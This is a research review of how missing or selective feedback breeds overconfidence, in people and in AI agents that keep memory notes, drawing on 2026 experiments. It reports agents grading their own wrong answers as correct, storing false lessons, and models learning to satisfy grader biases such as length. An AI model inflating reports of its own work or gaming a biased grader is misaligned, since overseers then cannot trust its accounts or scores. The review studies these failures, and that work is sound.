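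Earlier experiments reviewed in the study found that people underestimate delays and that even short delays can seriously harm their decisions. Participants still struggled when they had practice, full information about the task, or a financial incentive to do well. People also tend to learn from effects that soon follow their actions. A factory manager who cuts maintenance will see lower costs this month, and when a machine breaks down two years later, he may blame the machine. He would then have learned the wrong lesson even though he eventually had all the relevant facts.

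### Whether feedback is enough

If missing feedback causes overconfidence, supplying it should help. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) ran two experiments in which people forecast inflation and then learned the actual figure. The participants became less overconfident, and their forecasts, which had been too high, improved. Both improvements lasted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that the participants had learned something and weren't just trying harder while being checked.

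However, feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, by Huffman and colleagues, studied managers who regularly competed in performance tournaments and so knew their past results. Judged against statistical predictions based on those results, 48 percent of the managers were overconfident about their next result and only 21 percent were underconfident. Managers with a lot of experience were just as overconfident. The researchers link this to memory, since managers tended to remember their past results as better than they were.

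People can also become confident without any record of success. In one experiment by Dana and colleagues, participants preferred an interview with random answers to no interview at all. Interviewers can make sense of almost anything an applicant says, so the conversation seems informative even when it isn't. Kahneman's army assessors still felt confident even after they learned how poor their forecasts were. Missing feedback is therefore one of several causes of unjustified confidence. Its main effect may be to make the confidence last longer, because people who never hear about their mistakes have little reason to change their minds.

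### A worked example with 1,000 tasks

The last kind of selective feedback depends on which mistakes other people notice and report. The surfacing rate is the share of a worker's mistakes that anyone reports back to her. Suppose a worker does 1,000 tasks and gets 30 percent wrong, with a surfacing rate of 5 percent. She makes 300 mistakes and hears about 15 of them, so her visible error rate is 1.5 percent. If she takes silence as a sign of success, she will think she is right 98.5 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent.

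The 15 reports may also leave out whole categories of mistakes. If the 300 mistakes are of ten kinds, with 30 of each, each kind has about a one in five chance of never being reported (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). On average, the worker will hear nothing about two of the ten.

Suppose she tries a new way of working that cuts her true error rate from 30 to 25 percent. Her visible error rate would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 percent, or from about 15 reports per 1,000 tasks to between 12 and 13. Chance alone could easily change the count by that much. If she did 1,000 tasks each way, the better method would have roughly a one in three chance of producing at least as many reports as the old one.

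How many tasks would she need to detect the improvement? The standard approximation for comparing two error rates is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of tasks she must do with each method, and p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates she can observe. The value 1.96 sets her risk of seeing a difference that isn't there at 5 percent. The value 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size.

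| | Full feedback | Only 5% of mistakes surface |
|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate, old method | 30% | 1.5% |
| Observed error rate, new method | 25% | 1.25% |
| Tasks needed with each method | About 1,250 | About 34,000 |
| Mistakes she would hear about, old and new method | About 375 and 312 | About 510 and 425 |

She needs a few hundred known mistakes either way, but with so few reports, collecting them takes about 27 times as much work. At ten tasks a day, she could finish the comparison in about eight months of continuous work with full feedback, but would need more than 18 years if she learned only of the mistakes that surfaced.

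The calculation assumes that both methods get equally hard tasks, that the tasks don't affect each other, and that nobody complains about correct work. It also assumes that every mistake has the same 5 percent chance of surfacing. This assumption is the least realistic, because people notice some mistakes much more easily than others.

Suppose 100 of her 300 mistakes are blatant and 200 are subtle. People report 15 percent of the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. She still gets 15 reports per 1,000 tasks, a visible error rate of 1.5 percent. But she hears only about blatant mistakes, and if she is diligent she will learn to avoid them. Once she has eliminated them all, the reports will stop, although 20 percent of her work will still be wrong.

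She used to get 30 percent of her work wrong and has since improved, but the complaints would also have stopped if she had kept making as many mistakes and only learned to make the blatant ones look plausible.

Using statistics won't prevent this if she starts from the wrong assumption. After 1,000 tasks with no reported errors, she can be 95 percent confident that the visible error rate is below about 0.3 percent. If she still believes that 1 in 20 mistakes is reported, she will multiply by 20 and conclude that at most 6 percent of her work is wrong, which is less than a third of the true figure.

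## Where does an AI agent's feedback come from, and how does it differ from a person's?

A doctor or fund manager learns on the job from one stream of cases, with whatever feedback the job provides. An AI agent acquires skill through four channels, each with a different source of feedback. Developers first train a model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score comes from a verifier in the second channel and from a grader, meaning a person or another model that judges the answer, in the third. The fourth channel is experience memory, which the agent may keep once it is at work. An agent can therefore have had excellent feedback in training and get almost none in use.

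| How the agent learns | What corrects it | How feedback can fail | How validity can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | The word that actually came next | The text rarely shows whether the writer was right | The writers may be discussing something nobody can predict |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | A software test or a known answer | The check misses some kinds of mistake | Correct answers may depend on luck |
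| Reinforcement learning with graders | A score from a person or another model | The grader overlooks mistakes or rewards the wrong qualities | The qualities a grader can see may say little about later results |
| Experience memory | Whatever the agent observes at work, and sometimes a score or a complaint | Nobody tells the agent that it failed | The environment changes after the agent writes a note |

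### What each channel can and cannot correct

In the first channel, the model reads a passage and predicts the next word, and training then adjusts it toward the word that actually came next. *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, describes this as a type of imitation learning, because it pushes the model to recreate the patterns in what people wrote. This is very good feedback on text, since a correction immediately follows every word. But if a fund manager writes that he sold a stock at just the right time, training pushes the model toward predicting his sentence whether or not it is true. In Hogarth's terms, this is a kind environment for learning how people write, but it can be a wicked one for learning whether they are right.

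In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that without contact with the real world, an agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge." For example, an agent that learned from human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from it 1,000 years ago might have explained them by God.

Some of an AI agent's feedback comes from verifiers, which are programs that check its work. Developers use them mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. The feedback is fast and clear, and the subjects have strong regularities. People also become experts under these conditions. But a verifier corrects only what it checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, points out that rewarding the right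 final answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach it. A program can also pass every test and then fail on an input that nobody tested. The survey adds that for the vast majority of real-world tasks, no program can check whether the work is correct.

For many of those tasks, developers use graders. People may score the model's answers or choose the better of two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method in which developers write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. A language model judges the answer against each criterion, and software combines the results into one score. Grading is harder than checking a sum because, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out, an open-ended request can have many good answers, and a poor answer may satisfy part of the request.

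Model graders also make both random and systematic errors. According to reliability studies cited in *Judging the Judges* (2026), a single model grader's scores vary from one run to the next, and they also depend on an answer's length and its position among the answers being compared. The variation between runs should average out over many scores, but length bias won't, so a model trained on those scores will learn to write longer answers if they score better.

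Feedback from human graders has a different problem, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. An expert who approves an AI system's health advice usually does so without seeing whether anyone's health improved. The model gets feedback quickly, but that feedback is the expert's opinion, so any mistake the expert cannot see earns the same reward as good work.

The fourth channel, the notes an agent keeps between runs, is the closest to human experience on the job. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) lists several systems that keep such notes, including Reflexion, which stores written reflections on the feedback from each task, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable procedures. The feedback that corrects these notes depends on where the agent works. When Zhao and colleagues withheld the verifier's feedback from some of their agents, the agents still saw the results of their actions, changes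 in the environment and error messages. In a simulated household task, the withheld report marked two of four goal conditions as unmet, including one about switching something on. An agent without that report can see that all its commands worked and still not know that it has failed the task.

Outside the laboratory, there may be no report of whether the agent succeeded. *Echo* (2026) describes agents that gather vast amounts of experience in real workplaces but have no automatic way to tell whether the result is what the user wanted. Validity can also fail here after an agent has learned a correct lesson, for example when the environment changes and the agent's experience goes out of date, which *Experience Rot* (2026) studies.

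### The claim that AI skill follows checkability

Several AI researchers have argued that the quality of feedback determines what AI can learn to do. One statement of this view is the "verifier's law" that Jason Wei proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* in 2025. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei considers a task verifiable to the extent that:

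- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A check takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

Wei observes that some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. Other problems are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Developers can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a large set of tests in advance. Training then consists of many small, informative corrections, and Wei thinks this is the basic reason AI can learn to solve verifiable tasks. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and measures them. It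 can work on puzzles such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size.

Wei's list mostly describes prompt, clear feedback in large amounts. Wei covers the other requirement for expertise, validity, with the phrase "possible to solve". A computer could check millions of guesses at a lottery draw in a second, but no training would help, because the draw has no pattern. Wei's two conditions are therefore much the same as Kahneman and Klein's, although Wei's essay does not mention research on human expertise.

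His evidence has a gap like the one in a hiring manager's records. He notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far, but he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore consists almost entirely of checkable tasks. If AI had become very good at work that is hard to check, researchers would have had trouble showing it. The law also claims proportionality, but he gives no scale for verifiability, so it is better used as a rule of thumb than as something to measure.

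Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in *Verifiability* in November 2025. In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify every step. For today's AI, it is whether a machine can verify the result. To practice a task, the AI must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. A lot of professional work doesn't allow starting over. For example, a lawyer cannot negotiate the same settlement a thousand times with an opponent who forgets each attempt.

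Karpathy allows that a model may gain skill without verification, either by carrying over what it learned elsewhere, which he describes as "fingers crossed", or by imitating people, which he considers a weaker method. He uses verifiability to explain why language models progress quickly in mathematics and code and lag in creative and strategic work. Anyone more optimistic therefore disagrees with him largely about how much skill transfers from work that software can check to work that it can't.

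Silver and Sutton think more kinds of work can become checkable. They agree that human graders limit an agent, because it cannot discover a strategy that the graders fail to appreciate. They propose replacing graders with "grounded rewards", meaning measurements of what happened after the agent acted. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would set a goal such as getting fitter, and a separate program would learn which measurements fit that goal, using the user's satisfaction to correct its choices.

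Silver and Sutton write that there will be no shortage of such signals. That is probably true, but having many measurements does not guarantee good feedback on a particular decision. In one of their examples, an agent tries to reduce global warming and learns from carbon dioxide levels. Those levels respond slowly and depend on billions of other decisions, so the agent could learn almost nothing from them about its own advice. Similarly, a user's resting heart rate may improve because of a new job rather than the agent's advice. Late, ambiguous outcomes like these also mislead human experts. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn to predict the consequences of their actions, but they would have to learn this from the same signals.

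### Who has compared agents with human experts

Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) make the most direct use of Hogarth's framework in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need*. They compare a language model to human procedural memory, which lets a pianist play a practiced piece automatically. They argue that such a model does well in kind environments but has "no way to successfully navigate wicked learning environments." In their example, a store's chatbot recommends products to a customer, who then abruptly leaves. The chatbot cannot tell whether the customer was dissatisfied, distracted or undecided, and it has no record of the visit when the customer returns.

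Wheeler and Jeunen propose adding a separate learning program that tracks which messages work for which customers and passes this information to the language model that writes the text. The program would choose among options by Thompson sampling, which tries each one about as often as it is likely to be the best. Options that did badly at first would still get an occasional trial, which should weaken the hot stove effect. The program would also discard old results so it could follow changes in taste. But it would still need feedback to learn from, and Wheeler and Jeunen acknowledge that even a purchase might indicate either satisfaction or acquiescence. Their design addresses changing conditions and forgetting more than it addresses missing feedback.

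Wheeler and Jeunen define a kind environment by stable rules, repeated patterns and clear feedback, and a wicked one by shifting rules, sparse feedback and novelty. These definitions are broader than Hogarth's and combine low validity with poor feedback, so their argument cannot show which of the two would make an agent fail. Their article reports no experiment, and both work at Aampe, which sells customer-engagement software. Some of their objections apply mainly to models without memory. They consider systems that store summaries of past conversations, but think these capture only "surface-level recaps".

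Two other papers start from Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for reliable expert judgment. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, a company's technical report, use the conditions as a guide to building a model for quick judgments. The model returns probabilities without writing out any reasoning, and the last stage of its training uses the outcomes of actions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, apply the conditions to the people who grade AI. They argue that experts should set the standards in fields where expert judgment is reliable, and they suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may qualify. But Shanteau, whom they cite in support, found that intelligence analysts and court judges performed poorly. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues also validate their automated grader by its agreement with experts, which cannot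 show whether the experts are right.

The comparison also appears in looser forms:

- *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) starts from experts who feel the same certainty outside their field as inside it, and extends the idea to AI systems that must send each question to a suitable component.
- In a blog post, Walton (2026) writes that AI tools are astonishing at "pattern-rich, feedback-dense work" but that their confidence far exceeds their competence in areas such as product strategy. This is almost exactly what the human research would predict, though he offers it as an impression.
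- Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, writes about "wicked problems" in the sense used in planning, so the shared word does not make his work an application of Hogarth.

### Five differences that could break the comparison

Agents begin with the written record of many professions. A trainee doctor reads some textbooks and then depends on her own cases, while a language model has been trained on a large amount of what doctors have published, including checked results. An agent might therefore need little feedback of its own. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model analyzed recorded conversations with experts and wrote down the knowledge behind them. Its answers depended on having enough conversations, which suggests that it was learning how the experts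 made decisions. Like Goldberg's statistical copies of clinicians, such a model might even apply experts' habits more consistently than the experts do.

But the written record also contains the professions' mistakes. A model that had read every medical book of 1700 would have recommended bloodletting. Learning how experts decide is also different from learning whether they decide well. This difference would matter only if agents outperformed the professionals they learned from in fields where those professionals got poor feedback. Researchers would have to measure that by outcomes, because agreement with experts would prove little.

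Copies of an agent can also pool their experience. The worker in the earlier example, who learned of only 5 percent of her mistakes, needed more than 18 years to compare two methods. A thousand copies of an agent working at her pace would finish the comparison in a week. Pooling can also help with false lessons. *Is this machine playing?* proposes that agents share their notes, because different agents had recorded different false beliefs and some had recorded none.

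Pooling feedback across copies helps much less when they all make the same mistake, which is likely if they run on the same model. It also can't help with kinds of mistakes that nobody ever notices, because a thousand copies get no more feedback on those than one worker does.

Developers can let an agent replay past cases whose outcomes are known. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems an agent can check while solving them from sets of related problems that someone can check against recorded answers. A lender cannot know today whether a new borrower will repay, but an agent could practice on thousands of old loans and see each result immediately, without the delay that makes such work hard for people to learn.

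Replay can sometimes show what would have happened after a different choice. Ding and colleagues trained their model in a software environment that could label every available action with its likely results. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions from such environments rose from 50.6 to 64.8 percent. This training avoided selective feedback, but the test resembled the training, so the gain is weak evidence of better judgment elsewhere. Courts and hospitals cannot try every option, so an agent that learns from their records inherits their selective feedback. The agent may also have read the outcomes during training and could be recalling them. Evidence that replay improves judgment would have to come from new cases, judged before anyone knew the results.

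An AI agent can also train on far more cases than any person. Someone who handled a case every six minutes for 10,000 hours would see 100,000 cases. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, started with about that many human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, each checked by software. At that scale, a model could learn from cues too weak for anyone to notice in a career, and random errors in the feedback should matter less. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards.

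More training would extend the range of tasks an agent can learn, but it cannot create a pattern where none exists or correct a systematic error. If the grader is biased, more training could make the agent better at satisfying the bias. The amount of training would undermine the comparison with human experts only if the errors in the agent's feedback are mostly random, or if the skill it gains from reliable feedback carries over to work without feedback. Records of measured results seem to help with new cases of the same kind. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well models could predict the gains from untried changes in five research environments. Records of earlier experiments in the same environment improved the predictions in all five, and the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings rose by 0.27.

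The last difference is that people learn from every case. Silver and Sutton note that little or no information typically carries over from one conversation with a language model to the next. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton has since co-founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. People have an advantage here because a model without memory does not improve until a developer retrains it. But such a model also will not take years without feedback as proof that it is right, so it cannot develop the human pattern in which confidence grows and skill does not.

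Experience memory gives agents that ability, along with its risks. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes some systems that periodically build the notes into the model. This would make false lessons harder to find and delete. Developers can also train the next model on records of the current one at work. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) suggests combining such records with judgments made in hindsight. Those judgments would have the same gaps as a manager's, since people can only mark the mistakes they notice. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks with and without notes, never tell it about its mistakes, and track its accuracy and confidence.

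## Do agents teach themselves wrong lessons when nobody corrects them?

Several experiments from 2026 come close to that test. In most of them, an agent writes notes about its own work with little or no information about whether the work was right. The agents often taught themselves wrong lessons. They misread their failures, rated many of their wrong answers as correct, and sometimes gave up a good method after bad luck. Research on people would predict all of this, but it would less easily predict that some agents improved anyway.

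### Learning only from failures

Zhao and colleagues ran the harshest version, testing ten models in four simulated settings: household chores, customer service, online shopping, and tasks on ordinary websites. Each model started with no notes and worked one at a time through tasks it had previously failed three times out of three. It reviewed each failed run and updated its notes, but after an occasional success it moved on without updating them. It could see the results of its actions, but nobody told it whether it had completed a task, or that every run it reviewed was a failure.

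The researchers compared three ways of keeping notes. ReasoningBank adds short lessons to a growing list, SkillOpt keeps editing one instruction document, and Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with procedures for particular kinds of task. They measured whether the agent could complete the task it had just failed and how well it did on a fixed set of new tasks.

The notes sometimes helped with the old tasks. On the websites, agents completed between 3.5 and 15.4 percent of those tasks on another try. Some of these successes were probably luck, since a model that can do a task one time in ten has about a two in three chance of failing it four times in a row. The notes rarely helped with new tasks, and agents sometimes did worse with the notes than without them.

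| Model and type of notes | Setting | New tasks, before learning | New tasks, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Discussion website | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Discussion website | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration website | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | Online shopping | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | Online shopping | 27.4 | 27.7 |
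| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | Online shopping | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The shopping figures are average scores out of 100, with partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the customer's requirements. The website tests were small. The discussion site had only 27 new tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B's drop there was from seven successes to two. But the pattern held across most of the models and settings. Even after three of the models worked through 800 failed household tasks, four times as many as in the main test, they showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

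The one large gain in the table came with SkillOpt, which tests each edit on a separate set of tasks and keeps it only if the score improves. The agent never sees those scores, but SkillOpt uses them to reject some of the agent's bad edits, so the process includes a little outside correction even when the agent gets none.

### How agents misread their failures

Three paid annotators read a sample of the updates that two of the models made to their notes, and sorted the errors into four types. The table shows the share of updates with each type of error when both models used Evo-Harness on household tasks. One update can contain several errors.

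| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success: crediting a step that contributed to the failure | Praising a search that used up all the available steps | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Misattribution: blaming the wrong cause, or missing the real one | Taking the filters on the wrong shopping page as proof of having reached the right page | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Distortion: making a rule broader or more certain than the evidence | Turning "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page | 31.5% | 25.7% |
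| Harmful guidance: advice likely to cause more failures | Telling agents to stop troubleshooting after three attempts, though repairs remain | 36.2% | 23.9% |

In one household task, the agent had 30 steps to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent 20 steps searching ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. Nobody told it that it had failed. It then wrote a lesson advising agents to search every container of one kind before trying another, and described its own search as a success. Its account was coherent, like the stories that make people overconfident, because the agent did find the statue.

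GPT-5.6 Sol generally made fewer of these errors than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B, but in customer service it credited harmful steps in 31.7 percent of its updates, compared with 27.9 percent for Qwen.

Wrong lessons were only part of the problem. The researchers also removed every note that a person had not confirmed as correct, and the remaining notes helped a little more with the old tasks in all five combinations of model, notes and setting tested. But on new tasks, four of the five agents did no better than without notes, because the correct notes were too closely tied to the steps of the original task to help elsewhere.

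### Why successes helped more than verdicts

Missing feedback seems to explain only part of the poor results. Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-27B the verifier's verdict on each failed run, along with details such as which requirements it had missed, and its performance on new tasks improved slightly. Letting the agent return to the task for ten more steps to investigate what had gone wrong also helped a little. Learning from successful runs helped much more than either.

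This result complicates the comparison with people, because Kahneman and Klein emphasize learning about mistakes. But the successful runs contained feedback too. The researchers had selected them with an external verifier, so the agent learned only from work already confirmed as good. In a low-feedback domain, nobody could sort the runs this way.

The two groups of runs also differed in difficulty. The failures came from tasks the model had failed in all three attempts, and the successes came from tasks it had completed in all three. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from seeing success and how much from learning on tasks within the model's reach.

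A learner that nearly always fails also learns less from a verdict, because it should already expect to have failed. The details in the verifier's report may not help with later tasks either. Learning that one customer's order should have gone to a particular address teaches the agent little about how to handle the next customer. The researchers also tried a random mix of tasks that the agent had completed and tasks that it had failed. Verdicts helped more there, presumably because the agent could use them to identify which runs to copy. When every run succeeded, the verdicts often made no difference.

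The random mix of successes and failures without verdicts is the closest match to a job with poor feedback, because the agent does some work well and some badly and nobody tells it which is which. Its performance on new tasks still generally improved, though less than when it learned only from successes. The model could already do many of the tasks, and a record of a good run may help it even without a label. This evidence comes from one model, and most of it appears in graphs without exact figures.

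### Agents that grade themselves

Outside an experiment, an agent may have to judge its own work. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that store each answer with their own grade for it, then consult these records when a similar question comes up. They first asked models to answer factual questions and grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 percent, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini marked 54 percent. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they did not establish the right answers in exactly the same way for each one.

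A high grade on a wrong answer can do lasting harm if the agent prefers its highest-rated memories, because it will then consult that answer more often. Suppose an agent has stored 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones, and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(grade/T), where a lower T means a stronger preference for high grades. With T = 0.5 and accurate grades of 0 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, 5.5 percent of the memories it consults will be wrong. If it grades every answer 1, that rises to 30 percent.

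Inflated grades can also do harm when the agent chooses memories only by how similar their questions are to the current one. The agent still sees the grade next to each old answer, and may rely more on answers it once marked correct.

To see how this plays out over time, the researchers used BIRD, a test in which an agent answers 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, their agent looked up its four most similar past attempts, wrote a query, graded it, and stored the result. It accepted 76 percent of its wrong queries and 90 percent of its right ones, so the grades did little to separate them. The researchers describe the loop with two equations, where p is the share of trusted memories that are wrong:

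error rate = 0.32 + 0.38p

next p = (error rate × 0.76) / [error rate × 0.76 + (1 − error rate) × 0.90]

An agent that starts with no wrong memories makes 32 errors in 100 questions and accepts about 24 of them. It also accepts about 61 of its 68 right answers, so 28 percent of the memories it trusts are wrong. Those wrong memories raise its error rate to about 43 percent, which raises the share of trusted memories that are wrong to 39 percent. That share levels off at about 45 percent, compared with 42 percent in the agent's actual memory. The rates used in this calculation come from the same runs, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

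| Agent | First run | Second run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Memory with its own grades | 53.8% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Memory with corrected grades | 55.7% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

To correct the grades, a program lowered the grade of any query that showed signs of error the agent could have noticed without knowing the answer, such as crashing, returning nothing, or searching for a name that was not in the question. About 90 percent of the queries it flagged were wrong. Lowering their grades raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, and the gain was statistically clear in both runs.

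The agent that graded itself still did better than the one with no memory, but only by 1.6 points, or about 25 questions. This difference rests on two runs, so it may not be reliable. But there is no sign that a memory full of mistakes it had overrated made the agent less accurate than having no memory. The agent resembles the overconfident professionals in that it had accepted most of its mistakes as correct.

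### When a second opinion does not help

The obvious fix is to have another model check the grades. According to Asadolahi and colleagues, a checker must meet two requirements to be useful. Its scores have to track whether answers are right, and its mistakes must be largely unrelated to the agent's mistakes. The researchers call this the Error-Independence Assumption. Their mathematics gives the largest share of the variation in the agent's grading errors that a checker can remove:

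share removed = (1 − β)² / [(1 − β)² + σ²]

β is the share of the agent's grading error that the checker repeats, from 0 to 1. σ² is the variance of the checker's other errors divided by the variance of the agent's errors. When σ² is 0.5, a checker that repeats a tenth of the agent's error can remove at most 62 percent of the variance in that error, and one that repeats eight tenths can remove at most 7 percent. If β is 1, checking cannot help, whatever the value of σ².

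The researchers tried several checkers on the factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded. Before any correction, Haiku's grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Checker | How well it tracks the truth | How closely its errors follow Haiku's | Grades and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, acting as a critic | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
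| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Three GPT-5.4 models, averaged | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| A checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 shared many of Haiku's mistakes even though it comes from a different company, perhaps because the two models were trained on much of the same text. Averaging three models did not remove the errors they had in common.

The last checker worked because it had information that Haiku lacked. This was an easy case, because someone can look up the answers to factual questions. An agent whose work has no published answer would need other independent evidence, such as the crashed queries that the database agent saw.

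### Lessons from bad luck

Even accurate feedback can mislead a learner who reads too much into one result. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even if the person who made it could not have known the outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described this tendency, called outcome bias, in 1988. *Lessons from Luck* tested whether a chance result can bias an agent's decisions through its notes.

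The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales data, each with two tools that did the same job. A log showed that one tool was clearly more reliable. In one sample log, it had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other tool in 145. A model reviewed a run in which an agent had sensibly chosen the better tool, but the tool had failed because of a temporary fault. The model wrote a lesson from this run, following a lightly adapted version of ReasoningBank's instructions. A fresh copy of the same model then read the full log, the result of the last run, and one note, and chose a tool for the next run.

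The models chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when the note was the lesson from the failure, and 0.4 percent of the time when it was irrelevant or a lesson written after a success. The lesson from the failure gave the models no new evidence about the tools, because they already had the log and knew about the failure.

Some of the switching may have been reasonable, since a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken. Half of the logs included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, which removed that reason to switch. The effect was 18.1 percentage points without the note and 4.2 with it, so only the 4.2 points are clearly an error.

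The 11 models also varied widely around the average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time after reading the lesson, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 27.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The study classes five models as having an effect below 10 points, but two of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, still showed effects of about 5 and 3 points.

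Lucky successes did not mislead the models, although outcome bias should also make a bad decision look good when it happens to succeed. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, the models chose it again 0.4 percent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 percent with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that ReasoningBank uses different instructions after a failure, asking the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that someone made a mistake. Telling the model to judge whether the decision had been sound at the time cut the error rate from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using a single neutral instruction for both outcomes, with the option of changing nothing, cut it to 3.1 percent.

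The pattern resembles the start of the hot stove effect, but the experiment covered only one decision after one lesson, so it cannot show whether an agent would keep avoiding the better tool. The reader also had the whole log, which many agents at work would not have. Kazuki Nakayashiki, the sole author, published the plan before collecting the data but relied on language models for most of the work, and no outside person has reviewed the study.

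### What a wrong lesson costs

In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) examine the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error, approves of it on reflection, and stores it as advice. In their example, an airline does not let customers pay for changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to use one, and the payment is rejected. It concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order and writes a note to reorder them and try again.

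The researchers looked at shop customer-service tasks with at least one failed run. When a single agent reflected on its own work, 22 percent of the lessons it stored were traps. The researchers then picked new tasks in which an agent had retrieved one of these lessons, and ran them with the lesson kept, removed or corrected.

| What the agent read | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
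|---|---|---|
| The wrong lesson | 50% | 40% |
| No lesson in its place | 30% | 55% |
| A corrected lesson | 20% | 65% |

Without the lesson, the agent would have made the same error in 30 percent of the runs, so the wrong lesson added 20 percentage points. Each row covers only 60 runs, on tasks that the researchers chose because the agent had retrieved a bad lesson. The table shows that such lessons can do harm, but not how much harm they do in ordinary work.

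Deleting a wrong lesson may not remove the error, because the agent may still have records of runs in which it followed the lesson and could draw the same conclusion from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction, but their direct evidence for it is limited to associations between earlier and later lessons. They also compared agents that kept different kinds of memory, using three models in three settings. Agents that stored only records of their runs succeeded on 53.5 percent of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0 percent for agents that stored only the lessons they had drawn and 49.3 percent for those that stored both. The best agents, at 59.9 percent, kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterward.

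These agents did record whether each task had succeeded, so missing feedback doesn't fully explain why their stored lessons were weak. Even so, agents with the lessons did better than a basic agent without memory, whose published scores average 40.6 percent. Unlike the managers who remembered their past results as better than they were, an agent can reread exactly what it did, although the record may not show whether it was right.

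A lesson can also be correct for the task it came from and wrong for others that merely look similar. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that many lessons helped on closely related tasks but did harm on the lookalikes. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones, and stating more narrowly when a lesson applied fixed many of the harmful ones. The paper proposes treating each lesson as a hypothesis, which the agent keeps only if it helps on related tasks, passes tests on the lookalikes, and does not make the agent fail tasks it could already do. With this check, 3.6 percent of the lessons the agent kept were harmful. However, the check needs a verifier for every test, so it is least available in low-feedback domains.

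### Learning by comparing attempts

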